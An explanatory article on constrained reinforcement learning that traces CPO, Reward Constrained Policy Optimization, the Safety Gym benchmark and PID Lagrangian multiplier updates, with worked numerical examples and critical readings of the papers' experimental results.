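# Reward Constrained Policy Optimization (RCPO): its reception and legacy in safe reinforcement learning

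## Constrained reinforcement learning and Constrained Policy Optimization, to 2017

Reward Constrained Policy Optimization (RCPO) is a method for training a reinforcement learning agent to maximize reward while keeping a measured cost, such as a robot's motor torque, under a limit. In *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) penalized that cost and had the algorithm learn the penalty's weight during training, so that engineers don't have to set it by hand. Learning the weight was not a new idea, and control theorists had proved more than a decade earlier that algorithms of this kind converge. A rival method from 2017, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), was designed for the harder goal of holding the cost near its limit throughout training, not only at the end.

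### Rewards, costs and hand-set penalties

In reinforcement learning an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes a state, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Its policy, π, is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network with parameters θ, and training adjusts θ to raise the expected return

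J_R(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where the discount factor γ, a number just below 1, makes later rewards count a little less than earlier ones.

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) has a cost signal beside the reward. The cost might be 1 at every step a robot spends in a forbidden area and 0 otherwise. J_C(π) is the expected discounted sum of these costs, the designer sets a limit d, and the problem becomes

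maximize J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

A policy is feasible if its expected cost is at most d. Because the limit applies to an expectation, a feasible policy can still exceed d on some runs. A CMDP can have several costs, each with its own limit, but one is enough to understand what follows.

Many engineers use reward shaping instead of a constraint. They multiply the cost by a fixed weight, subtract it from the reward, and train as usual. A designer usually knows what limit is acceptable but not which weight will produce it, and Achiam (2021), in *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, points out that nobody can check this before training. Even a weight that yields a safe final policy doesn't keep the agent safe while it is still learning.

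Results can also be sensitive to the penalty weight. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated four-legged "ant" robot to run around a circle of radius 10, with a penalty for straying more than 3 units to either side of a centre line. With a penalty weight of 1, the ant ignored the penalty and strayed a great deal. With a weight of 5, it stayed within the limits but never learned to earn any reward. A weight also does not carry over from one robot to the next. Tessler and colleagues wanted average motor torque below 25% and tried a fixed weight of 0.1 on several simulated robots. The humanoid averaged 28.5%. HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, averaged 13.9%, but its reward fell from about 2,990 without any penalty to roughly zero.

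### Learning the weight

The standard alternative is to treat the weight as an unknown and solve for it. Attach a Lagrange multiplier λ ≥ 0 to the constraint and form the Lagrangian

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d).

Suppose an opponent sees the policy and then picks λ to minimize L. If the policy is feasible, J_C − d is zero or negative, so λ = 0 minimizes L, which then equals J_R. If the policy is infeasible, the opponent can drive L to minus infinity by raising λ without bound. Choosing the best policy against this opponent is therefore the same as solving the original constrained problem.

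Algorithms work with the order reversed:

min over λ ≥ 0 of max over π of J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d).

This form is convenient because, for any fixed λ, the inner problem is ordinary reinforcement learning on the reward r − λc. Swapping the order of the minimization and maximization can change the answer, but not when the CMDP is finite and the policy is unrestricted, because the problem is then a linear program. This guarantee does not extend to policies represented by a neural network of fixed size.

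The derivative of L with respect to λ is −(J_C − d). A step downhill of size η, clipped so that λ never goes negative, gives the basic multiplier update:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)).

Meanwhile, the policy parameters are updated by gradient ascent on J_R − λJ_C. Methods that alternate this step with updates to λ are called Lagrangian or primal-dual methods, and *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) still presents this pair of updates as the basic recipe.

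As a made-up example, suppose the cost limit is d = 10, the multiplier is λ = 0.4 and its step size is η = 0.01. The agent can choose a fast behaviour with reward 100 and cost 30, or a careful one with reward 90 and cost 10. Leaving out the term λd, which is the same for both, the fast behaviour scores 100 − 0.4 × 30 = 88 and the careful one 90 − 0.4 × 10 = 86, so the agent chooses the fast one. Its cost is 20 over the limit, so λ rises by 0.01 × 20 = 0.2 to 0.6. The fast behaviour now scores 82 and the careful one 84, so the agent switches. Its cost is then exactly 10, and λ stops changing.

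With η = 0.001 the same change would take six updates, since λ has to pass 0.5 and rises by only 0.02 each time. The agent would break the limit throughout. A larger η reduces the number of updates needed but makes λ change more in response to noise in the cost estimates.

Constrained actor-critic algorithms predate deep reinforcement learning. In these algorithms, an actor learns to choose actions and a critic learns to estimate how much reward or cost will follow. Panda and Bhatnagar (2023), in *Finite-Time Analysis of Three-Timescale Constrained Actor-Critic…*, trace them back to Borkar (2005), who proved convergence in *An Actor-Critic Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Processes* for problems small enough that a table can hold a separate value for each state. Bhatnagar (2010), in *An actor–critic algorithm with function approximation*, replaced the table with an approximating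 function and allowed several constraints on discounted costs. Bhatnagar and Lakshmanan (2012), in *An Online Actor–Critic Algorithm with Function Approximation for Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, did the same for long-run average costs and tried the algorithm on routing traffic through a network of queues with limits on queue length.

The proofs rely on timescale separation, in which the critic learns fastest, the actor more slowly, and λ slowest of all. Because λ is nearly constant while the actor adapts, the actor is solving an almost fixed problem. The actor has also nearly finished adapting to each value of λ, so the measured cost reflects the behavior that the current weight produces. Neither approximation holds if λ moves as fast as the policy. The proofs establish convergence to a locally optimal solution, which need not be the best one. Panda and Bhatnagar later derived a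 convergence rate for their algorithm, which needs on the order of ε^−2.5 samples, ignoring logarithmic factors, to bring the squared gradient of the Lagrangian down to ε. An earlier analysis had found the same order for unconstrained actor-critic learning.

### Feasible at the end, or all the way through

These theorems describe the end result of training but don't cover how the agent behaves during training. In the worked example above, the agent broke the limit before λ had risen enough to prevent it.

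Whether constraint violations during training matter depends on where the training happens. In a simulator, a crash does no harm and only the final policy counts. On a factory floor, every intermediate policy controls real machinery near real people. A constrained method should therefore produce a feasible final policy and commit few violations during training, but it can do well on one and badly on the other. Learning a multiplier is a way to make the final policy feasible. Achiam and colleagues were mainly concerned with violations during training, and they contrasted CPO with primal-dual work such as *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015), which had proved convergence to locally optimal policies under limits on the risk of high total cost.

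### How CPO works

Each CPO update begins by running the current policy, π_k, and collecting a batch of experience. The algorithm then has to predict how much reward and cost a changed policy would bring without running every candidate. It does so with advantages. The cost advantage A_C(s, a) is the extra expected cost of taking action a in state s compared with what π_k does there on average. CPO estimates the cost of a candidate π as

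J_C(π) ≈ J_C(π_k) + E[A_C(s, a)] / (1 − γ),

with states drawn from the old policy's experience and actions from the new policy. The reward gets the same treatment. The approximation neglects the fact that a new policy visits new states, which hardly matters for a tiny change and can matter a great deal for a big one.

CPO therefore keeps the candidate policy within a trust region around the current policy. The average KL divergence between the two, a standard measure of how much their action probabilities differ, may not exceed a small number δ. CPO takes the trust region from trust region policy optimization (TRPO), an earlier algorithm with no constraints on cost.

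Inside the trust region CPO solves a simplified problem. Let x be the change in θ, g and b the gradients of the estimated reward and cost, and c = J_C(π_k) − d the present excess over the limit, which is negative when there is room to spare. The matrix H describes how quickly the KL divergence grows as θ moves. The problem is to

maximize gᵀx subject to c + bᵀx ≤ 0 and ½xᵀHx ≤ δ.

With a single constraint the solution has a closed form. Writing μ for the multiplier on the trust region,

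x = H⁻¹(g − λb)/μ, with λ = max(0, (μc + gᵀH⁻¹b) / (bᵀH⁻¹b)).

Here λ is the weight on cost, as in the Lagrangian method, but CPO recomputes it at every update from the current gradients and the current excess, then discards it. When the changes that raise reward also raise cost, gᵀH⁻¹b is large and so is λ. When the policy is well below the limit, λ is zero and CPO takes an ordinary TRPO step.

Because the gradients come from samples and the problem treats curved functions as straight lines, the proposed step may still break the limit. CPO therefore runs a backtracking line search, shrinking the step until the sampled estimates satisfy both the cost limit and the trust region. Sometimes the current policy is so far over the limit that no step inside the trust region can bring it back. CPO then forgets about reward and takes a recovery step,

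x = −√(2δ / (bᵀH⁻¹b)) · H⁻¹b,

which only lowers the cost, again with a line search.

### The bound on violations

Achiam and colleagues proved that if the new policy solves the trust-region problem exactly, before the straight-line simplification, its cost satisfies

J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε_C / (1 − γ)².

The left side is the true expected cost of the new policy and d is the limit, so the last term is the worst possible overshoot. It grows with the square root of the trust region's size δ. The factor ε_C is the largest absolute value, across all states, of the average cost advantage of the new policy's actions, and it includes states the agent almost never reaches. The discount factor γ enters through (1 − γ)² because a small change in behaviour can keep producing costs for a long time when future costs are only slightly discounted.

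With the settings of the 2017 experiments, γ = 0.995 and δ = 0.01, the overshoot term is about 5,600 times ε_C. To guarantee a cost below 11 when the limit is 10, ε_C would have to be under 0.0002, in tasks where a single step in an unsafe state costs 1. The bound is therefore almost useless as a numerical guarantee, but it shows which quantities the overshoot depends on and that a smaller trust region tightens it. Achiam and colleagues also derived a stricter update that keeps every policy feasible if the starting policy is, but they did not use it because its steps would be too small to be practical. Their abstract claims only "near-constraint satisfaction at each iteration", and even this rests more on the experiments than on the bound.

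In most of the experiments, CPO added a further margin of safety for the same reason. It constrained the true cost plus a learned estimate of the probability of entering an unsafe state within the next 5 steps for the simplest robot and 20 for the others.

### The 2017 comparison

The experiments used two tasks, Circle and Gather. In Circle, the robot earns reward for running around a wide circle but must stay within a safe strip narrower than the circle. In Gather, it collects apples and must avoid bombs. The robots were a point mass, an ant and a simple humanoid with ten controls, and the team trained every combination except the humanoid in Gather. Cost limits ranged from 0.1 in the easiest Gather task to 10 in the harder Circle tasks. Each result is an average over 5 random seeds for the point mass and 10 for the other robots.

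Achiam and colleagues compared CPO mainly with a primal-dual method that used the basic multiplier update. They gave this method the same trust region and line search as CPO, so the two differed in how they set λ. The comparison is therefore a fairly clean test of a learned multiplier against one solved afresh at each update. Plain TRPO, which ignores the cost, exceeded the limit in all five environments, so the constraints were binding.

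CPO held the cost close to the limit in every task, and almost exactly on it in the two point-mass tasks. The primal-dual method usually reached a feasible policy eventually, but overshot or over-corrected first. It failed most clearly with the ant in Circle. Cost stayed near the limit until the ant learned to run, at about iteration 350, and then rose sharply. By then λ had settled at a value suited to a slow ant, and it was slow to adjust. Starting λ very high, at 1,000, kept the point mass feasible but could cut its reward substantially.

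Unlike the primal-dual method, CPO also needs no learning rate for λ. Achiam and colleagues found this choice important, because λ fails to enforce the limit if the rate is too low, and the agent becomes overly cautious after every violation if it is too high. They tried two rates, 0.001 and 0.01, and reported results for 0.01, which worked better. That is a small search for such an important setting, and a constant rate was only the simplest option.

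The comparison has other weaknesses. It relies on reading learning curves by eye, with no count of violations over all of training, and in four of the five environments the curves show the inflated cost instead of the true one. A separate test with the ant partly addresses the second problem, since it suggested that CPO came close to the true limit even without the inflation. Achiam repeated the results in the 2021 thesis but added that "the story is complicated and merits further analysis", having by then seen CPO do worse than Lagrangian methods on a larger benchmark. The thesis also recommends replacing the visual comparison with the average cost over all of training, reported separately from the cost of the final policy.

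## What RCPO added and what its authors showed, 2018–2019

CPO and the primal-dual method tested against it both limit a discounted sum of costs. Tessler and colleagues wanted to limit other quantities, such as a robot's average motor torque or a vehicle's probability of crashing, which the usual critic cannot learn directly. They therefore trained the actor and critic on a discounted sum as a stand-in, while adjusting λ according to the quantity the designer wants to limit. They presented the method as a poster at the 2019 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine learning conference.

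### Costs that do not add up

A critic doesn't have to wait for the end of an episode to learn. It relies on the Bellman equation,

V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)],

where V(s) is the expected discounted reward from state s onward and s′ is the next state. After a single step the algorithm compares its old estimate V(s) with r + γV(s′) and moves the estimate a little towards that target. The same trick works for any cost that is a discounted sum.

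The current cost and an estimate for the next state are not enough to compute an average over an episode of unknown length. Suppose a robot uses 40% of its maximum torque now and will average 20% over the rest of the episode. The average from here on is 30% if one step remains after this one, but 22% if nine remain.

One way around this is Monte Carlo estimation, which runs each episode to the end, computes the constraint, and uses the result to adjust every action taken. It works for any function of the per-step costs, including the maximum, but it is noisy because each action gets credit or blame for everything else in the episode. It also fits badly with popular actor-critic algorithms such as PPO, which update from a short stretch of experience and use the critic to estimate the rest.

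Tessler and colleagues present the ability to handle such "general constraints" as their main novelty, but they slightly overstate the distinction between these and other constraints. If every episode has the same known length, average torque is an undiscounted sum divided by a constant, which a separate cost critic could learn. A cost critic could also learn the probability of a crash that ends the episode. Bhatnagar and Lakshmanan had also published an actor-critic algorithm for long-run average costs in 2012. The difficulty does arise for robots that can fall over and end an episode early, and for constraints that are not sums of any kind.

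### The algorithm

RCPO needs two things from the designer: a cost c for each step, and a constraint computed from those costs over a whole episode. From here on, J_C(π) means the expected value of that constraint, whatever its form, and the requirement is still J_C(π) ≤ d. The guiding penalty is a different quantity,

G(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …].

At every step, the algorithm subtracts the weighted cost from the reward, giving a penalized reward r − λc. A single critic learns the discounted sum of this penalized reward, and the actor shifts towards actions that turn out better than the critic's estimate. When an episode ends, the algorithm measures the true constraint and uses the result to update the multiplier λ in the usual way, so the true constraint determines how heavily the cost counts in the penalized reward.

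In an example with invented numbers, the multiplier is λ = 2 and the discount factor is γ = 0.99. The robot takes an action that earns a reward of 1 and uses torque 0.4, so the penalized reward is 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2. The critic's estimate is 50 for both the current state and the next one. The critic's target for the current state is 0.2 + 0.99 × 50 = 49.7, which is 0.3 below its estimate, so the critic lowers the estimate and the actor makes that action less likely. With the same reward and torque 0.2, the target would have been 50.1, which is above the estimate, so the actor would have made the gentler action more likely.

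The episode ends with an average torque of 0.31, which is 0.06 over the limit, so λ rises from 2 to 2.006. The same forceful action would now receive a penalized reward of 0.1976 instead of 0.2, a change small enough for the critic to track.

The example also shows why λ can't be updated from the guiding penalty. A steady torque of 0.31 over a long episode has a discounted sum of about 31, which can't be meaningfully compared with a limit of 0.25. If λ were updated from that sum, it would keep rising long after the robot had met the real constraint.

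Using one critic makes RCPO easy to add to existing code, since the only changes are a modified reward and one extra number, λ, to update. But the critic's estimates are correct only for the λ under which it learned them. An algorithm with separate critics for reward and cost could recombine their estimates as soon as λ changed, whereas RCPO's single critic has to relearn the sum, which is another reason to change λ slowly.

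The method doesn't depend on a particular training algorithm. Tessler and colleagues ran it with A2C, a standard actor-critic algorithm, and with PPO. In an earlier draft, they also wrote out a version for DQN, which learns the value of each action and has no separate actor.

### What the theorem guarantees

The convergence theorem for RCPO applies when every local minimum of the guiding penalty G is a feasible policy, meaning one with J_C(π) ≤ d. A local minimum is a policy from which no small change in parameters would lower G. Under this condition, RCPO converges with probability 1 to a fixed point whose policy is feasible.

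While the policy is over the limit, λ keeps rising. Eventually the penalty outweighs the reward, and the actor is in effect just minimizing G. It can then converge only to a local minimum of G, which is feasible by assumption.

The proof also requires bounded rewards and noise, and iterates that stay stable. Each sequence of step sizes must sum to infinity, while the squares must have a finite sum. The usual timescale separation must also hold, meaning that the ratios of λ's step size to the actor's and of the actor's to the critic's both shrink to zero. Step sizes of 1/k for λ, 1/k^0.8 for the actor and 1/k^0.6 for the critic meet these conditions, where k counts the updates. The rover experiment described below did not follow this order, since the actor's learning rate (0.001) was higher than the critic's (0.0005).

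The assumption about local minima is hard to check for a neural network. Tessler and colleagues defend it with the example of a torque limit. A robot that applies no torque has the lowest possible average and discounted sum of torque, so if gradient descent can reach that policy from any starting point, the assumption holds.

It fails, for example, in a task of 1,000 steps with a limit of 0.25 on the average cost, where only two behaviours are possible. The first incurs a cost of 1 per step for 100 steps, then nothing. Its average cost is 0.1, so it is feasible, but with γ = 0.99 its guiding penalty is about 63. The second incurs no cost for the first 100 steps, then 0.5 per step for the remaining 900. Its average cost is 0.45, well over the limit, but its guiding penalty is only about 18 because discounting shrinks the later costs. Raising λ therefore pushes the agent towards the behaviour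 that breaks the constraint, and λ keeps rising because the constraint stays broken.

Tessler and colleagues write that the guiding penalty isn't safe to use in such cases. They suggest going back to Monte Carlo estimates of the true constraint, which gives up the critic's lower variance and its ability to learn from shorter samples. This still requires every local minimum of the true constraint to be feasible. If some are not, the algorithm may settle on an infeasible policy, and the constraint then acts only as a regularizer, pushing towards lower cost with a strength that depends on the largest value λ may take.

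Even when the assumptions hold, the theorem does not guarantee that the fixed point is the best feasible policy. The fixed point may not even be a local optimum of the constrained problem, because the actor trades reward against discounted cost and the constraint may weigh costs differently. The theorem also does not limit violations during training. The basic algorithm starts with λ = 0, so the first policies learn with no penalty.

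### The Mars rover

The first experiment compared RCPO with the direct Lagrangian method, which trains the policy on Monte Carlo estimates of the true constraint. A simulated rover starts in the top left corner of a grid and must reach the top right corner without hitting a rock. The rover moves in the chosen direction 95% of the time and at random otherwise. Each step reduces the reward by 0.01, and a crash ends the episode. The constraint limits the probability of crashing to 0.01 in one test and 0.5 in the other.

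Without the penalty, the rover could do well by crashing into the nearest rock, because it would then stop losing reward at each step. Tessler and colleagues started λ at 0.6, the amount of reward the rover loses in 60 steps, to shorten the early phase of training. To make the rover explore more of the grid, they also began some episodes from random squares, doing so less often as training went on.

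RCPO converged faster and with less variance than the direct method at both limits. In the earlier draft, Tessler and colleagues attribute this to discounting. They argue that a rover can usually undo a move, so an action has little influence on a crash much later, and discounting later penalties removes noise from the estimate. This is plausible, but RCPO also used a critic for the penalty, which the direct method did not, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. It is also the only experiment that compares RCPO with another method that learns λ, and it uses one small grid where the guiding penalty and the true constraint count the same event.

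### Six robots and a torque limit

The larger experiment used six simulated robots from MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The aim was to prolong the life of the motors by keeping average torque below 25% of the maximum. Tessler and colleagues trained each robot with PPO for one million samples and compared RCPO with four fixed penalty weights: 0, 0.00001, 0.1 and 100. The table gives final torque and reward for RCPO, for training without a penalty (weight 0), and for the nonzero fixed weight that earned the most reward while meeting the limit.

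| Robot | No penalty | Best nonzero fixed weight within the limit | RCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4%, reward 94.4 | 2.4%, reward 11.7 (λ = 100) | 24%, reward 72.7 |
| Walker2d | 24.6%, reward 3,364.1 | 13.6%, reward 823.5 (λ = 0.1) | 25.2%, reward 591.6 |
| Hopper | 31.5%, reward 2,610.7 | 15.7%, reward 865.9 (λ = 0.1) | 26%, reward 1,138.5 |
| Humanoid | 28.6%, reward 617.1 | none | 24.3%, reward 606.1 |
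| HalfCheetah | 37.8%, reward 2,989.5 | 13.9%, reward −0.4 (λ = 0.1) | 26.7%, reward 1,547.1 |
| Ant | 36.7%, reward 1,313.1 | 16.6%, reward 1,012.2 (λ = 0.1) | 15.2%, reward 1,031.5 |

The Swimmer and Humanoid results are the best evidence for the method. On Swimmer, RCPO met the limit and kept about three quarters of the reward earned without a penalty, while the only fixed penalty weight that met the limit left the swimmer barely moving. On Humanoid, RCPO met the limit with almost no loss of reward, and no fixed weight met it.

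However, RCPO finished above the limit on three of the six robots, by 0.2 percentage points on Walker2d, 1 on Hopper and 1.7 on HalfCheetah. Tessler and colleagues describe all six results as feasible "or near feasible". For the rover, they had used a stricter standard, counting a result as valid only if it was at or below the limit. RCPO failed that standard on half of the robots. The extra torque may be too small to matter for motor wear, but on these three robots RCPO did not reach the theorem's feasible endpoint.

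RCPO's worst result was on Walker2d, where training with no penalty already met the torque limit, at 24.6%, and earned a reward of 3,364.1. RCPO used slightly more torque and earned 82% less. The fixed weight of 0.1 also beat RCPO, earning more reward with about half the torque. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that Walker2d is the exception to RCPO's advantage over fixed weights. One possible cause is that torque exceeded the limit early in training, which raised λ and led the robot into a poor gait that it never left.

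Ant missed the limit in the other direction, with its cost ending far below it at 15.2%. λ stops changing only when the cost equals the limit or λ has fallen to zero. So either λ was still falling when training stopped, or it had reached zero and the ant was stuck. The methods' rewards differ little here, since even a weight of 100 left the reward at 957.2. Much of the reward probably came from a bonus for staying upright.

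The table also gives an unintended measure of noise, because a penalty weight of 0.00001 is too small to have any real effect on training and its results should match those with no penalty. On Swimmer, torque was 37.4% with the tiny weight and 30.4% with no penalty. On Hopper, the reward was 1,768.2 with the tiny weight and 2,610.7 with no penalty. These differences are larger than any of RCPO's overshoots and much larger than its 2% lead in reward on Ant. They also make the unpenalized result on Walker2d less certain, because the run with the tiny weight ended over the limit, at 28.4% torque. The large gaps on Swimmer and HalfCheetah are harder to attribute to chance.

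With a penalty weight of 100, Humanoid's torque should have dropped sharply, but it was 30.5%, higher than with no penalty, and reward fell to 119.4. The humanoid probably learned to fall over quickly. Ending the episode stops further penalties, which lowers their discounted sum but does not lower the average torque over the few steps the robot took. If so, the result bears on the theorem, because reducing the guiding penalty did not reduce the average torque limited by the true constraint in one of the paper's own tasks, although RCPO itself avoided this problem there.

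Tessler and colleagues conclude that a suitable fixed weight is hard to choose in advance, and their results support that. But the four weights they tested were too far apart to show that RCPO beats a well-tuned fixed weight. On HalfCheetah, raising the weight from 0.00001 to 0.1 cut torque from 40.8% to 13.9%, and an engineer aiming for 25% would have tried a weight in between. RCPO's practical advantage is that it can spare the designer this search, though the designer must still choose a learning rate for λ.

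### RCPO beside CPO

Tessler and colleagues claim in a table that RCPO handles discounted sums, handles averages (under the theorem's assumptions, according to a footnote), needs no prior knowledge, and is "reward agnostic", meaning that rescaling the reward doesn't change the result. In the same table, CPO lacks only the ability to handle averages, and reward shaping has every property except being reward agnostic, since a fixed weight that suits one reward scale is wrong for another.

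The table makes RCPO look somewhat more novel than it was. Any method that learns λ can, at least in principle, do without prior knowledge and adapt to the scale of the reward, and such methods had existed since at least 2005. RCPO added the use of a discounted penalty for the actor and critic while keeping the true constraint for λ. It also added a convergence proof for that arrangement and a demonstration with deep networks.

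RCPO's authors did not test it against CPO, explaining that CPO handles discounted sums, while the rover and the robots had other kinds of constraints. That is true, but a comparison was still possible. According to the paper, RCPO accepts discounted sums without modification, so they could have tested it on the Circle and Gather tasks that Achiam and colleagues had used the year before. They could also have used CPO to train the six robots on the guiding penalty. A steady torque of 25% has a discounted sum of about 25 when γ = 0.99, and they could have used that as an approximate limit.

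The missing comparison matters because CPO was built to limit violations during training, which RCPO's theorem doesn't cover. Tessler and colleagues proposed combining the two methods, since the guiding penalty is a kind of cost that CPO can handle. This would combine CPO's control over each update with RCPO's wider range of constraints. During training, however, CPO's bound would apply to the discounted guiding penalty, so average torque could still exceed its limit.

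Tessler and colleagues also had to deal with instability in λ, so in the robot experiments they reduced its learning rate during training "to avoid oscillations". The theorem calls for shrinking steps anyway, but in a run of fixed length they leave λ slow to respond if, late in training, the robot discovers a faster way of moving with a higher constraint cost, as the ant did in the 2017 Circle task.

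## Safety Gym and the PID Lagrangian, 2019–2020

The RCPO paper did not compare its method with CPO. In November 2019, researchers at OpenAI compared CPO with two methods that, like RCPO, learn a multiplier. They used many more tasks than the 2017 experiments had covered, and this time the methods with learned multipliers performed better. These methods still had a serious fault, which was that their costs tended to swing above and below the limit for much of training. A 2020 paper traced this to the multiplier update that RCPO also uses.

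### The Safety Gym benchmark

Safety Gym is a set of simulated tasks in which a robot moves around a cluttered arena. The robots are Point, which has one control for turning and one for driving; Car, which has two driven wheels; and Doggo, which has four legs and twelve joints. Each robot has three tasks (reaching goals, pressing buttons and pushing a box) at two levels of clutter, which makes 18 environments. The layout changes at random in every episode, so the robot can't memorize a safe route.

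The cost is 1 at any step where the robot does something unsafe, such as entering a danger zone or touching a moving obstacle. Episodes last 1,000 steps and the limit on the expected total cost per episode is d = 25, so a feasible policy is unsafe in at most 2.5% of steps on average.

In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) tested CPO, PPO, TRPO, and Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO that add a learned multiplier on cost. They trained the Point and Car robots for 10 million steps and the Doggo robot for 100 million, with three random seeds per environment. Besides final return and cost, they recorded the cost rate, the average cost per step over all of training.

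The table gives averages over the 18 environments, scaled so that plain PPO scores 1. A violation of 1 means the final cost exceeded the limit by as much as PPO's did, and 0 means it was at or below the limit.

| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
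| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

CPO earned far more reward than the Lagrangian methods, but it did so by exceeding the limit. Ray and colleagues rank any agent that fails the constraint below every agent that meets it, so the extra reward doesn't help CPO. The Lagrangian methods' small violations are close to what noise alone would produce, because a run that finishes under the limit counts as a violation of 0 instead of a negative one, and so can't cancel out a run that finishes slightly over.

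Both Lagrangian methods failed on Doggo, which accounts for a third of the environments, but the averages don't show this. Unconstrained PPO and TRPO both learned to walk, while PPO-Lagrangian's return was 0.0 and TRPO-Lagrangian's was 0.054. Their violations were only about 0.02, but a robot that makes little progress has few chances to hit things. The results for Point are better evidence that a learned multiplier works, since TRPO-Lagrangian earned a return of 0.565 with a violation of 0.014. That return is still only about 40% of what unconstrained TRPO earned with the same robot, and nobody knows how much of the gap is unavoidable for a safe policy.

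### A reversal of the 2017 result

In 2017, CPO had kept costs near the limit while the primal-dual method overshot it. Ray and colleagues say their finding contradicts this, which carries some weight because one of them, Achiam, was the lead author of the CPO paper. They attribute this to approximation errors in CPO that kept its costs above the limit in virtually all of the environments, and infer that these environments are harder than the tasks on which CPO had succeeded. OpenAI's post announcing the release, *Safety Gym* (2019), described the result as "overturning a previous result in the field" but also called the results preliminary.

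The Lagrangian methods also work from noisy estimates. A likely reason they cope better is that λ carries over from one update to the next. If the cost stays above the limit, for whatever reason, λ keeps rising until the cost comes down. CPO doesn't carry over a multiplier, so no correction builds up if its estimates are consistently too optimistic.

However, this test differed from the 2017 one because Ray and colleagues left out the learned predictor of unsafe states that had given CPO a margin of safety in most of the earlier experiments. They also tuned each class of algorithm by hand, and they warn that the results do not show any algorithm's best performance. Better tuning would have had to close a large gap, since CPO's violation was 0.593 and the others' were near 0.02, but the omitted safety margin was designed to address such violations.

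### How close the baselines are to RCPO

Ray and colleagues do not cite RCPO or test it. PPO-Lagrangian is a close relative, since Tessler and colleagues had also run their method on PPO, but the two handle cost differently. RCPO has one critic for the penalized reward, while Achiam describes PPO-Lagrangian as using separate sample-based estimates of return and cost. A later reimplementation, documented in Safe Policy Optimization's *Lagrangian Methods*, shows one way of combining such estimates. It calculates an advantage A_R for reward and another, A_C, for cost, and trains the actor on

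(A_R − λA_C) / (1 + λ).

Dividing by 1 + λ stops the policy from taking huge steps when λ is large.

Safety Gym would also have been a poor test of what was new in RCPO. Every episode has the same length, and the constraint is a plain sum of costs, which an ordinary cost critic can learn. The benchmark results therefore support learning a multiplier in general, but they can't show whether RCPO's single critic and guiding penalty help or hurt.

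### Why cost oscillates

*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) treats the multiplier update as a feedback controller, like a thermostat. The cost is the temperature, the limit is the thermostat's setting, and λ is the strength of the cooling. As long as λ stays above zero, it equals the running total of all past excesses over the limit, multiplied by its learning rate, K_I. Control engineers call this integral control, and it is known to respond late because it relies on a running total.

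In this example, the cost limit is 25, K_I = 0.01, λ starts at 0, and the costs over three updates are 40, 30 and 20. The last column uses a fix explained below.

| Cost | Excess over the limit | λ, basic update | λ, with proportional term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 15 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| 30 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 20 | −5 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

With the basic update, λ rises while the cost is already falling. The penalty weight is also 0.15 both when the cost is far over the limit and when it is safely under.

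Over a longer run this delay can make the cost oscillate. λ rises while the cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as the cost gets back down to the limit. The policy then faces the heaviest penalty just as it becomes feasible, and it keeps giving up reward to cut costs further. λ falls while the cost is under the limit and is lowest when the cost climbs back up to it, so the cost overshoots again. Stooke and colleagues found this pattern, with λ a quarter of a cycle behind the cost, when they trained Doggo to press buttons with a cost limit of 200. They saw oscillation or slow-settling overshoot in most Safety Gym environments.

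The mathematics is older. Platt and Barr had worked it out in 1988, in *Constrained Differential Optimization*, for neural systems that solve constrained problems. Write f for the negative of the return, g for the excess J_C − d, and treat training as continuous in time. The policy parameters and the multiplier then move according to

θ̇ = −∇f − λ∇g and λ̇ = K_I g,

where a dot means a rate of change. Differentiating the equation for θ and substituting the one for λ gives

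θ̈ + Aθ̇ + K_I g∇g = 0, with A = ∇²f + λ∇²g.

This has the form of the equation for a weight on a spring. The term K_I g∇g pulls the policy back towards the limit, and A acts as friction. With too little friction, the weight repeatedly swings past its resting point. A depends on how the reward and cost curve as the policy changes, which the designer doesn't choose. Platt and Barr proved convergence when A is positive definite, meaning there is friction in every direction, but nothing guarantees this for a neural network.

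Ray and colleagues had already acknowledged that a run with large oscillations can have the same cost rate, averaged over training, as a steady one, although it is clearly less desirable. Achiam writes that if exceeding the limit even once would be catastrophic, the oscillations rule out the Lagrangian method altogether.

### The proportional and derivative terms

Stooke and colleagues' remedy comes from the PID controller, a standard device in engineering whose name stands for proportional, integral and derivative. At each update they set

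λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂).

Here Δ = J_C − d is the current excess, I is the running total of past excesses, clipped so it never goes below zero, and ∂ is the rise in cost since an earlier measurement, or zero if the cost has fallen. With K_P = K_D = 0, the formula reduces to the usual multiplier update.

The proportional term K_PΔ responds immediately to the current excess. In the example, K_P = 0.02 adds 0.30, 0.10 and −0.10 to the three values of λ, which makes them 0.45, 0.30 and 0.05. The penalty is now largest when the cost is highest and close to zero once the policy is feasible. In the spring equation, the new term changes the friction from A to A + K_P∇g∇gᵀ. The added matrix never reduces the friction, whatever the shape of the reward and cost.

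The proportional term isn't enough on its own because it is zero when the cost is exactly at the limit. If the agent could still gain reward by exceeding the limit, some penalty has to remain to prevent that, and the running total provides it.

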